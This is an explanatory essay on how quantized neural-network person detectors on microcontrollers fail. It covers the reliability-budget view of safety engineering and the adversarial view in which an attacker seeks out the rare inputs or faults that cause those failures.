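# Why small errors in neural networks on embedded hardware can become security failures

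## Neural networks on small devices, and the ways their answers go wrong

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted by training on examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. Inference means running the trained network on a new input to get an answer. Much inference happens in data centres, but a good deal now happens next to the sensor, in doorbells, parking monitors and industrial machines. Many of these devices use a microcontroller, a cheap chip that combines a processor with its memory. Liu and Paaßen (2026), in *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs*, say the typical microcontroller has under 1 MB of memory and a clock speed of 40 to 500 MHz.

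No neural network on a small device is right every time. Its error rate is the share of inputs it gets wrong under stated conditions, and its accuracy is one minus that share. A wrong answer in a photo album does almost no harm, but one that controls a machine can injure someone, and some people may want that to happen.

A robot arm in a factory cell might work near people while a camera and a small person detector running on a microcontroller monitor the cell. The detector classifies each camera frame as showing a person, an automated vehicle, or an empty floor. If the class is "person", the controller must stop the arm. Otherwise, the arm keeps working.

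The cell is invented, but it closely resembles real systems. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) describes a detector that triggers a robot arm's safety stop for a human but leaves the arm running when a transport vehicle passes. In the factory cell described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a neural network estimates how much of the zone around the robot is occupied, and the robot stops fully if the estimate exceeds 0.1% of the inner zone. The paper presents this system as a research prototype without certification. Invanta's company announcement, *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), describes a commercial camera sensor that stops a machine when a person enters a critical zone. The sensor is certified to SIL 1, the lowest of the four integrity levels in the general standard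 for functional safety.

### From camera frame to action

The camera delivers a frame as a grid of pixel values, which the chip holds in working memory. The network processes them in layers. In each layer the processor multiplies input values by stored weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + b

Training sets a network's weights and biases. A microcontroller usually stores these numbers in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The network's basic operation is multiply-and-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total in a register called the accumulator. A realistic image network needs millions of these operations per frame.

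The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the answer. Software can turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so it never changes the answer, and many small devices output only the label of the top class.

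A separate rule then turns the class into an action. In *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) separate the two steps for a camera-controlled gate. The network maps an image to probabilities over "authorized" and "unauthorized", and a decision rule maps those probabilities to "grant" or "deny". They treat wrongly letting someone into the hazardous area as the safety failure and wrongly keeping someone out as a nuisance. Engineers use "component level" for what the network outputs and "system level" for what the gate or robot then does.

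The size of the disturbance needed to change an answer depends on the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the next one. Suppose one frame from the robot cell gives these made-up logits: person 4.1, vehicle 3.8, empty floor 0.6. (Softmax would make them 56%, 42% and 2%.) The answer is "person", and the arm stops. The margin is 0.3, so to change the answer to "vehicle", a disturbance has to raise the vehicle logit, lower the person logit, or do both, by more than 0.3 in total. The answer stands as long as no logit moves by as much as 0.15. If the worker steps into plain view and the logits become 9.0, 3.8 and 0.6, the margin grows to 5.2, and a disturbance has to move at least one logit by 2.6 or more before the arm fails to stop.

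The margin is measured at the output, and how far a changed pixel or weight moves the logits depends on every layer in between, so a tiny change in the right place can cross a wide margin. A wide margin also doesn't prove that the answer is correct, because a network can classify a crouching worker as a "vehicle" by a margin of 5.

### Eight bits instead of thirty-two

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) describes the layout as one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. This format covers values up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ with about seven decimal digits of precision. Quantization converts these numbers to 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, from −128 to 127.

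The usual recipe goes back to Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, and Google adopted it in its software for running networks on devices. A stored integer q stands for the real value

r = S(q − Z)

where the scale factor S is the size of one step and the zero point Z is the integer that stands for zero. Liu and Paaßen work through a range from −1 to +3. Dividing it into 256 steps gives S = 4/256 = 0.015625, with Z = −64. The value 0.73 then becomes the integer −17, which reads back as 0.734. Rounding costs at most half a step, about 0.008. Values outside the range fare worse, because the conversion clips them: 3.5 becomes 127 and reads back as 2.98.

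A toy neuron with three inputs shows the arithmetic. Let the input scale be 0.02 and the weight scale 0.005, with all zero points at 0.

| | Stored integers | Real values |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 50, −20, 90 | 1.0, −0.4, 1.8 |
| Weights | 40, 100, −10 | 0.2, 0.5, −0.05 |
| Products | 2000, −2000, −900 | 0.2, −0.2, −0.09 |
| Bias | 5000 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4100 | 0.41 |

The accumulator's scale is the product of the other two scales, 0.0001. Its totals soon exceed the range of eight bits, so the accumulator is 32 bits wide. The next layer also takes 8-bit inputs. If their scale is 0.05, the processor converts 0.41 to 8.2 steps and rounds to 8, which represents 0.40. It rescales with an integer multiplication and a bit shift, so it needs no floating-point arithmetic.

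The bias of 5000 would not fit in eight bits at that scale, so biases stay at 32 bits. Jacob and colleagues also wanted the extra precision because the network adds each bias to many outputs, and a rounding error in it would push all of them the same way. The extra width takes little storage. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) examined six image and speech networks, in which the 8-bit numbers held between 90.3% and 99.8% of all parameter bits. However, the extra width means that one flipped bit can change a bias much more than it could change a weight.

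Eight-bit weights take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit ones, and integer circuits are generally faster and use less energy. Some accelerators, such as Google's Coral Edge TPU, run only quantized networks. The speed advantage of 8 bits over 16 is less certain. On a common family of Arm microcontrollers, Liu and Paaßen counted 12 instructions for four multiply-and-accumulate steps at 8 bits and only 6 at 16 bits, because the processor's fast instruction takes 16-bit operands. Their 16-bit networks had roughly a tenth of the quantization error at similar speed and energy use. But 16-bit weights take twice the space, and 8 bits remains the standard choice.

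### What a small device goes without

Memory limits how accurate the network can be. In *Is Low Power Enough?*, Lee, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) compiled every standard model that would fit on either of two current microcontrollers and measured accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. On the low-power Apollo4 Plus, with 2.75 MB of working memory and 2 MB of storage for weights, the best model reached 62.0%. On the STM32N6, which has a neural accelerator and room for external memory, the best model reached 85.3%.

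Speed differed even more. One and the same model took 4.15 seconds per image on the Apollo4 Plus and 13.8 milliseconds on the STM32N6, which drew 41 times the power while active. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. At that pace a worker covers more than six and a half metres while the slower chip processes one image, and about two centimetres on the faster one. (A person detector is usually a smaller model than this, so the gap in a real cell would be less dramatic.)

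Tight budgets also reduce a device's ability to tolerate errors. Large networks contain more weights than they need, and the surplus can mask a few bad values, but as Breier and colleagues point out, compression for a small device often removes that redundancy. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits, typically seven for every 32 bits of data, so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit when it reads the word. Many cheap chips leave it out or protect only part of their memory. A second processor that repeats each computation and compares results would catch many faults in the first, but it requires more silicon and power. Manufacturers sell microcontrollers with both protections for cars and industrial safety equipment, so leaving them out is a choice about cost.

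### Four sources of a wrong answer

The most common source of wrong answers is ordinary error, when the hardware works correctly but the input is hard. Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024), in *Wake Vision*, trained small person detectors on a dataset of nearly six million images. Their best training recipe gave an accuracy of 85.7% on their own test set, so roughly one picture in seven was misclassified, and 89.3% on an older, easier one. They also grouped the test images by condition and scored each group with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed people and false alarms. Detectors trained on the cleaner part of the data scored 0.91 on people who filled most of the picture and 0.59 on people who took up less than a tenth of it. They scored 0.85 on dark images and 0.71 on depictions of people, such as a painting on a wall. Part of the weakness at a distance came from the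 training data, which left out people who took up less than 5% of the image. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will spot a worker at the far edge of a badly lit work cell.

Rounding differences can also cause wrong answers, and they are less noticeable. The developer may have tested the network in 32-bit floating point, while the device runs it in eight bits or with a software library that rounds differently. In the toy neuron above, rounding turned 0.41 into 0.40. Over many layers, such shifts can add up and change the network's answer for a frame with a margin of 0.3, though they are unlikely to do so for one with a margin of 5.2. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* states that the nature of deep learning rules out hard guarantees here.

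A fault is a disturbance that makes the hardware store or compute a wrong value. For example, radiation can flip a bit in memory, and a dip in the supply voltage can spoil a calculation. Engineers call an unintended bit flip of this kind a soft error. Silent data corruptions are harder to deal with, because the device keeps running and returns a wrong result with no error signal.

The remaining cause is an attack, in which someone produces the wrong answer on purpose. The attacker may alter only the input, creating an adversarial example. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial examples that cut the accuracy of an 8-bit image classifier from 85.3% to 38.0% without changing any pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The attacker may also cause a fault in the device, which is called fault injection. A bit flipped by an attacker is physically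 the same as one flipped by a cosmic ray, but the attacker can try to choose which bit flips and when.

### Safety, security and the ways in

Engineers have traditionally separated safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate harm. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robots and other machines that use AI, note that the two overlap once software moves physical things, because a laser aimed at a distance sensor can cause the same false reading and the same collision as an unlucky reflection. The EU's new Machinery Regulation will also cover both, requiring control systems to withstand unintentional influences as well as deliberate attempts to create a hazard, as the Swedish research institute RISE explains in *the regulation of machinery products increases focus on cybersecurity*. The regulation applies from 20 January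 2027, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Stay safe and get compliant*.

The distinction still matters for the analysis because a security argument needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can reach. On a small device, the attacker can reach four places.

- **The scene.** An attacker who never touches the device can change what is in front of the camera. Huckelberry and colleagues give the examples of a sticker on a licence plate and a pattern printed on clothing, which keep working for as long as the same model stays in use. Someone with brief physical access can also bypass the camera and feed false images into its data link.
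- **The memory.** Abumandour and colleagues study an attacker whose ordinary program runs on the same machine as the network and flips its stored bits with Rowhammer, the rapid and repeated access of neighbouring rows in a DRAM memory chip. A bare microcontroller usually has no DRAM and runs no strangers' programs, so this route mostly concerns larger devices.
- **The running chip.** Someone close enough can disturb the power supply or the clock, or aim a magnetic pulse or a laser at the circuit. With a laser, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, changed single bits as a microcontroller read them from flash, while the stored copy stayed intact.
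- **The supply chain.** Training data, downloaded models and software updates all pass through other hands. An attacker there can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that causes a misclassification only when a chosen trigger appears in the input.

There are three main competing views of what this means for the wrong answers that a good detector still gives.

On the first view, errors are failures whose rate a designer can measure and allow for. Collaborative robot applications, for example, commonly aim for between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, according to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026).

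On the second view, any remaining error is a target, because an attacker can search for the rare input or fault that causes it and then trigger the error at will.

On the third view, an error counts only if it changes what the machine does. This is why Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, could put an imperfect camera system into working robot cells. The system only advises the safety engineer and has no connection to the robot's stop.

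## First view: errors are a failure rate that can be budgeted

Reliability engineers start from the fact that every part eventually fails. Relays weld shut, wires break and memory cells flip. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a compendium for engineering students, quotes the standard definition of safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" and points out that "unacceptable" implies some risk always remains. The engineer's job is to decide how often the system may fail dangerously, measure how often each part does, and add redundancy or better parts until the total is within that limit. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) applies the same reasoning to chips that run neural networks. According to the paper, safety standards require designers to know how a device fails and to quantify the risk that remains, but not to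 eliminate every failure.

On this view, a neural network needs no special treatment. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and a detector that misses 1% of frames is another unreliable part.

### How large the budget is

Engineers measure rare failures in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. A part rated at 10 FIT fails on average once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous operation. But a million cars that each contain one such part and run 300 hours a year would have about three of these failures annually.

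Most targets come from two standards. IEC 61508, the general standard, defines safety integrity levels (SIL), of which 4 is the strictest. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles, and its levels (ASIL) run from A to D, with D the strictest.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | In FIT |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
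| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |
| ASIL A | no target | no target |
| ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | below 100 |
| ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ (required) | below 100 |
| ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ (required) | below 10 |

The SIL rows follow Lundteigen and apply to safety functions, such as a person detector in a busy robot cell, that run continuously or have to act at least once a year. For functions that act less often, IEC 61508 limits the probability of failure per use. The ASIL rows follow In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, which adds that ISO 26262 also allows other methods. Published summaries mostly agree on these numbers. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists ASIL A at roughly 10⁻⁶ per hour, but this is an approximation, since ASIL A has no numerical target. The common goal for collaborative robots, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶,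 matches SIL 2.

All the parts of a safety function share one failure budget. Suppose the robot cell's camera contributes 150 FIT, the microcontroller 300, the safety relay 200 and the arm's brake 100. If the failure of any one of them disables the stop, the rates add up to 750 FIT, which is below the SIL 2 limit of 1,000. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit rated at 3 FIT, which under ASIL D would leave 7 FIT for the other hardware.

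Only dangerous failures use up the budget. Texas Instruments (2021) rates one of its automotive communication chips at 19.31 FIT in total, of which 3.67 FIT counts towards the ISO 26262 target.

These targets cover random hardware failures but not the far more frequent mistakes a network makes on healthy hardware. At ten frames per second, a detector that gets 1% of frames wrong makes 360 errors an hour, or 360 billion FIT. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW dealt with such mistakes in its first car that lets the driver look away from the road. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to fix every error they identify. Werling and colleagues consider this unworkable for perception, because intensive testing will always turn up another missed pedestrian. Their framework treats such misses as probabilities and uses them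 to estimate collision risk.

One of their simplified examples shows how much redundancy can achieve. A car has a camera, a lidar (a laser distance sensor) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues cautiously put their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so that even the sensor with a perfect record gets a rate above zero. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss:

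p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

A system with three sensors that each fail about once in several hundred encounters therefore fails about once in 90,000 encounters. To show this by testing the finished car as a black box, the engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a failure.

### Why most random faults do no harm

The case is stronger for hardware faults, because most of them have little or no effect on a neural network's output. In the toy neuron from the previous section, the first weight is stored as 40, the first input is 50, and the neuron passes 8 to the next layer. If radiation flips the lowest bit of the weight, 40 becomes 41 and the total rises from 4100 to 4150. After rescaling, that is 8.3 steps instead of 8.2, which still rounds to 8. The result also rounds to 8 if the second-lowest bit flips. But a flip in the bit worth 64 changes the weight to 104, and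 the neuron passes on 15.

Larger errors can still disappear later in the network. Most image networks apply an activation function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If a fault changes a neuron's total from −0.2 to −0.9, the next layer receives zero either way. Many networks also use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch of neighbours and discards the others, along with any errors in them. An error that reaches the logits changes the predicted class only if it is large enough to overcome the margin.

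The damage a bit flip can do depends on the number format. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer weight changes it by at most 128 steps. Breier and colleagues note that the limited range of integer weights limits the effect of a flip. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the top bit of the exponent changes 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### What soft-error studies have measured

Li, Hari and colleagues set the pattern for this research in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017). They simulated an accelerator running four image classifiers in six number formats and flipped one random bit per run, with 3,000 flips for each storage element. In AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier, ReLU and pooling erased 84.36% of the faults before they reached the last layer, and few of the rest changed the top class. Only flips in high-order bits mattered.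 In a 32-bit format that could hold values up to about two million, 7.19% of faults changed AlexNet's answer, about 240 times the rate in a 32-bit format that only went up to 32.

Li and colleagues converted such percentages into a failure rate by multiplying the rate of bit flips per megabit of memory, the amount of memory, and the share of flips that change the answer. For the accelerator's main buffer, they used 20.49 FIT per megabit and 6.125 megabits, which gives about 125 FIT of raw bit flips. With AlexNet, 0.16% of these flips produced wrong answers, or 0.2 FIT. With ConvNet, a smaller classifier with five layers and ten classes, 69.7% did, or 87 FIT, which is almost nine times what ASIL D allows for the entire safety function. This difference matters for small devices because a network on a microcontroller is often closer in size to ConvNet than to AlexNet.

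ConvNet seems to be an extreme case, though. In their retrospective *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) collected results from several later studies, most of which injected errors directly into neuron outputs. Between about 0.1% and 1.6% of the faults changed a network's final output. For 8-bit classifiers of everyday photographs, the range was 0.15% to 0.8%.

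In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024), Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues examined a commercial accelerator that works alongside microcontrollers. They injected more than two million faults per application into a detailed simulation of the circuit. They estimate that the accelerator meets the hardware targets for ASIL B and C but not D, and that selective duplication and hardening would allow it to meet D with 38% more chip area. The most sensitive part was a small block that controls the order in which data flows through the chip, a kind of circuit that the 2017 simulation had left out. Tyagi and colleagues also assumed that error correction or parity checks protect the memories, so a cheap chip without that protection would do worse.

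Particle-beam experiments test real chips, including the parts that simulations omit. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a small digit-reading network on a reprogrammable chip in a neutron beam. In runs of about 20 minutes, its accuracy held steady at around 82%, as the budget view would predict. In six runs of about four hours, the network was also still learning, and its accuracy collapsed abruptly in two of them. The paper suggests that the collapses may involve faults other than the flipped weights its simulations covered.

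### Looking three times

For the everyday misses of a detector, the cheapest form of redundancy is to look again. Suppose the detector in the robot cell misses a person in 1% of frames, and the controller stops the arm as soon as any frame shows a person. If a worker is in view for three frames before coming within reach of the arm, the detector has to miss all three for the worker to be in danger:

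0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is once in a million entries. If workers enter the cell twice an hour, the arm fails to stop 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is within the range for SIL 1. A fourth frame brings the rate down to 2 × 10⁻⁸, within the range for SIL 3. (A SIL also sets requirements for architecture and development, so no detector earns one by arithmetic alone.)

At ten frames per second, four extra frames add a delay of 0.4 seconds, in which a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 64 centimetres. False alarms also limit the method. If the detector reports a person in 1% of empty frames, a rule that reacts to every detection would stop the arm 360 times an hour. A designer can require two detections in three frames instead, which raises the chance of missing the worker to about 3 in 10,000. More frames, a better detector or a second sensor can lower that chance again.

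This argument is strong because it needs only multiplication to get from a mediocre classifier to a dependable safety function, and a designer can check every number in it. However, it depends on two assumptions, that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely and that nobody chooses which errors occur.

### When one cause affects every frame

Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a worker who is far away, badly lit or crouching in one frame usually still is a tenth of a second later. The person detectors that Banbury and colleagues tested did much worse on people who took up little of the picture, so their misses cluster in particular situations.

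Suppose the detector recognises 99 workers out of 100 in every frame and never recognises the hundredth, who wears an unusual coat. It still misses 1% over all frames, so a test that reports only the average would give the same result as for the detector in the previous calculation. But its chance of missing a worker in three frames in a row is now 1 in 100 instead of 1 in a million, and it is still 1 in 100 for thirty frames.

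A less extreme case is more realistic. Let nine misses in ten be independent and one in ten come from a cause that lasts for as long as the worker is in view:

| Frames in view | Distance walked | Chance that all miss, independent errors | Chance that all miss, one miss in ten with a lasting cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 m | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 0.32 m | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 0.48 m | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
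| 4 | 0.64 m | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Frames after the second barely reduce the risk, because lasting causes keep it at 0.1% or above no matter how many frames are added. For the risk to come near one in a million, lasting causes would have to account for no more than about one miss in 10,000. A designer can only establish that by testing whole encounters, because unrelated photographs don't show whether a miss would persist from frame to frame.

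Hardware faults can last in the same way. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, ran an image classifier on an unprotected accelerator in a proton beam and fed it ten pictures, none of them of a bird, in random order. In one block of 100 inferences, the first 61 answers were correct and the other 39 were all "bird". Answers kept arriving at the normal pace, and neither the system log nor the power readings showed any sign of trouble. The wrong answers ended only because the experiment reloaded the accelerator on schedule.

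In the whole campaign, Memon and colleagues recorded 42 wrong answers among the 6,200 they could check, an error rate of 0.7%, but 39 of the 42 came in a row from one corrupted state. If errors had been independent, the chance of such a run from any given starting point would have been about 10⁻⁸⁵. Memon and colleagues recommend treating a run like this as a single failure, and recording how often such failures begin separately from how long they last. This one lasted about 0.9 seconds, long enough for a worker to walk 1.4 metres, and a rule based on three frames or thirty would have missed it. The experiment shows that a single fault can spoil many consecutive frames, but we can infer little from it about how often this would happen in a factory, because the beam was vastly more intense than natural radiation.

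Kučerák and colleagues found the same behaviour on a commercial USB accelerator, using magnetic pulses to simulate random disturbances in the laboratory. At sensitive spots on the chip, 18% to 31% of single pulses pushed the network's accuracy below 5%, where it stayed for every later image until someone reloaded the model.

Safety engineers know this problem as common-cause failure. Werling and colleagues assume independence in a first analysis because a camera, a lidar and a radar work on different principles, but their framework also includes a separate analysis of dependent performance. If fog blinded all three sensors in one encounter out of 1,000, the system would fail about 90 times as often as their calculation predicts. The budget method can account for shared causes if the designer measures them and budgets for them separately. Three frames from a single camera share far more causes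 of failure than three different sensors do, because the frames pass through the same lens, chip and network.

Measuring the error rate doesn't help in the same way if someone can deliberately choose inputs that cause errors. A miss rate of 1% applies to ordinary workers on ordinary days. Someone could try on coats in front of an identical detector until they find one that makes it miss them in 99 frames out of 100. They would then have a 97% chance of going undetected in three frames, while the detector's miss rate for everyone else would still be 1%.

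## Second view: any remaining error is something an attacker can find

The person who tried on coats in front of a detector changed only what the camera saw. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make models fail, start from this situation. An error rate is an average over inputs that arrive in their usual proportions, and an attacker can ignore those proportions. (The same reasoning applies to a model's stored bits, where an attacker can look for the most damaging one to flip.)

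The argument rests on the error set, the set of all inputs that a network gets wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares the probability that a random input falls inside this set, which is the error rate, with the distance from a given input to the nearest member of the set. The paper treats an image as a point with one coordinate for each pixel value, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

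The budget view relies on the error rate. An attacker who can alter an image slightly cares about the distance to the nearest error, which in high dimensions can be very short even when the error rate is low.

### How far away the nearest error is

The relationship is exact for a linear model, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The margin between the correct class and its rival then has the same form, w·x + c. The model is right wherever this margin is positive, so the error set is everything on the other side of the flat boundary where the margin is zero. An image with margin m lies at distance d = m/‖w‖ from that boundary, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w.

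Now add Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Most of this noise moves the image parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the answer. Only the part that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The model makes a mistake when this part is larger than d. Its error rate under noise is therefore

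μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The minus sign makes the distance positive, because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

Ford and colleagues work through a case with an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The noisy images are typically much farther from the original, at σ√n = 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54, because small changes in 3,072 values add up. A tester who adds random noise will therefore see one error in every hundred images at distance 5.54, although there is an error more than 20 times closer. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically move a point only about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

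Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.23 is about one step out of 255 per pixel value, which nobody would notice. Lowering the error rate increases this distance only slowly:

| Error rate in noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance to the nearest error | Average change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 1.1 steps of 255 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 1.7 steps |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 2.2 steps |
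| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.60 | 2.8 steps |

Cutting the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion is an enormous improvement to a reliability engineer, but an attacker who can set every pixel just has to change each value by about three steps instead of one.

### Real networks

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes them. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong. They then searched for a nearby error with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error while keeping the total change within a limit. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear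 prediction. The largest deviation came from a network trained on adversarial examples, whose errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

One ImageNet example is a photograph of a panda. With noise of σ = 0.08, typical noisy copies were at a distance of about 31 from the original, and the network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024. The formula therefore gives the right order of magnitude for one wrong class, but another class may have much closer errors.

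The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality sets a limit for boundaries of any shape. If a model gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, where μ is less than one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit. Ford and colleagues estimated the median for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found it close to the limit. These networks could therefore hardly become more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

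However, the theorem covers only the noisy copies, not the clean image. A contrived model could be right about everything within 5.7 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong about everything beyond. With σ = 0.1, it would also misclassify about 1% of the noisy copies, and the typical copy would be close to an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image would be 5.7 away from the nearest error instead of 0.23. The evidence that errors are close to clean photographs comes from experiments.

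*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, describes an artificial task in which the ordinary error rate does limit the distance to the nearest error. The network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one around it. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. Yet a deliberate search found errors on the inner sphere that this random testing had missed, at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

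In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a newer explanation of why image networks have errors so close to correctly classified pictures. They sampled the region of inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. This region extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. Most of the region looks like noise to a person, but because it extends in so many directions, almost any picture is near it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust had about 250. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the number of dimensions causes the weakness.

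### Errors in noise and ordinary errors

The μ in these formulas is the share of noisy copies of one image that a network gets wrong, not its error rate on ordinary test images. Ford and colleagues report that a normally trained network classified 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while one trained on noisy images classified only 77.5% correctly in noise of σ = 0.15. A designer therefore can't use a person detector's 1% miss rate as μ to calculate how close the nearest error is.

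For real images, there may be no fixed relationship between ordinary error and distance. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the digits but was an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A low error rate on digits therefore does not by itself force errors to be nearby, and there is room to push them farther away.

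Kindermans and Staats (2022) found in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that ordinary errors and attack errors can also differ in kind. They trained a network on 66 million generated images of curves to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. Because they controlled how each curve was made, they could compute the correct answer for any variation of it and estimate how close an image was to a borderline case. The network was right 98.75% of the time. Of the images it got wrong, 53% were very close to the borderline and would also be difficult for a person, compared with 6% of all images that were this close.

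Kindermans and Staats then altered the pixels by amounts that were hard to see, and accuracy fell to 12.86%. The new errors turned up almost everywhere, including on curves with large, obvious crossings. But when the attack could only reshape the curve, so that the result was still a normal image of a curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Training with random noise raised accuracy under the pixel attack to 92.84%.

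This result weakens the claim that any remaining error is a target, because most of the errors the attack exploited were of a different kind from those an ordinary test had found. But it doesn't support the budget view either, since a designer can learn little from a low measured error rate about how many errors of that different kind there are. The noise remedy also has limits. At twice the resolution, with the same change per pixel, accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%, and Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that similar training had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

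### Trying until something works

An attacker can also do without the geometry and simply keep trying. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a network has an error rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tries one input will almost always fail. Over 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and over 3,000 it is 95%. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls the simplest version of this attack the "test set attack". The attacker feeds in ordinary, unaltered inputs until the network gets one wrong, which works against any network with a non-zero error rate.

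An attacker can find errors much faster with slightly less ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues took a digit classifier already trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel value and drew a straight line at a random angle across each digit. People can still read a digit with a line through it, but in half the cases the network made a mistake within six tries.

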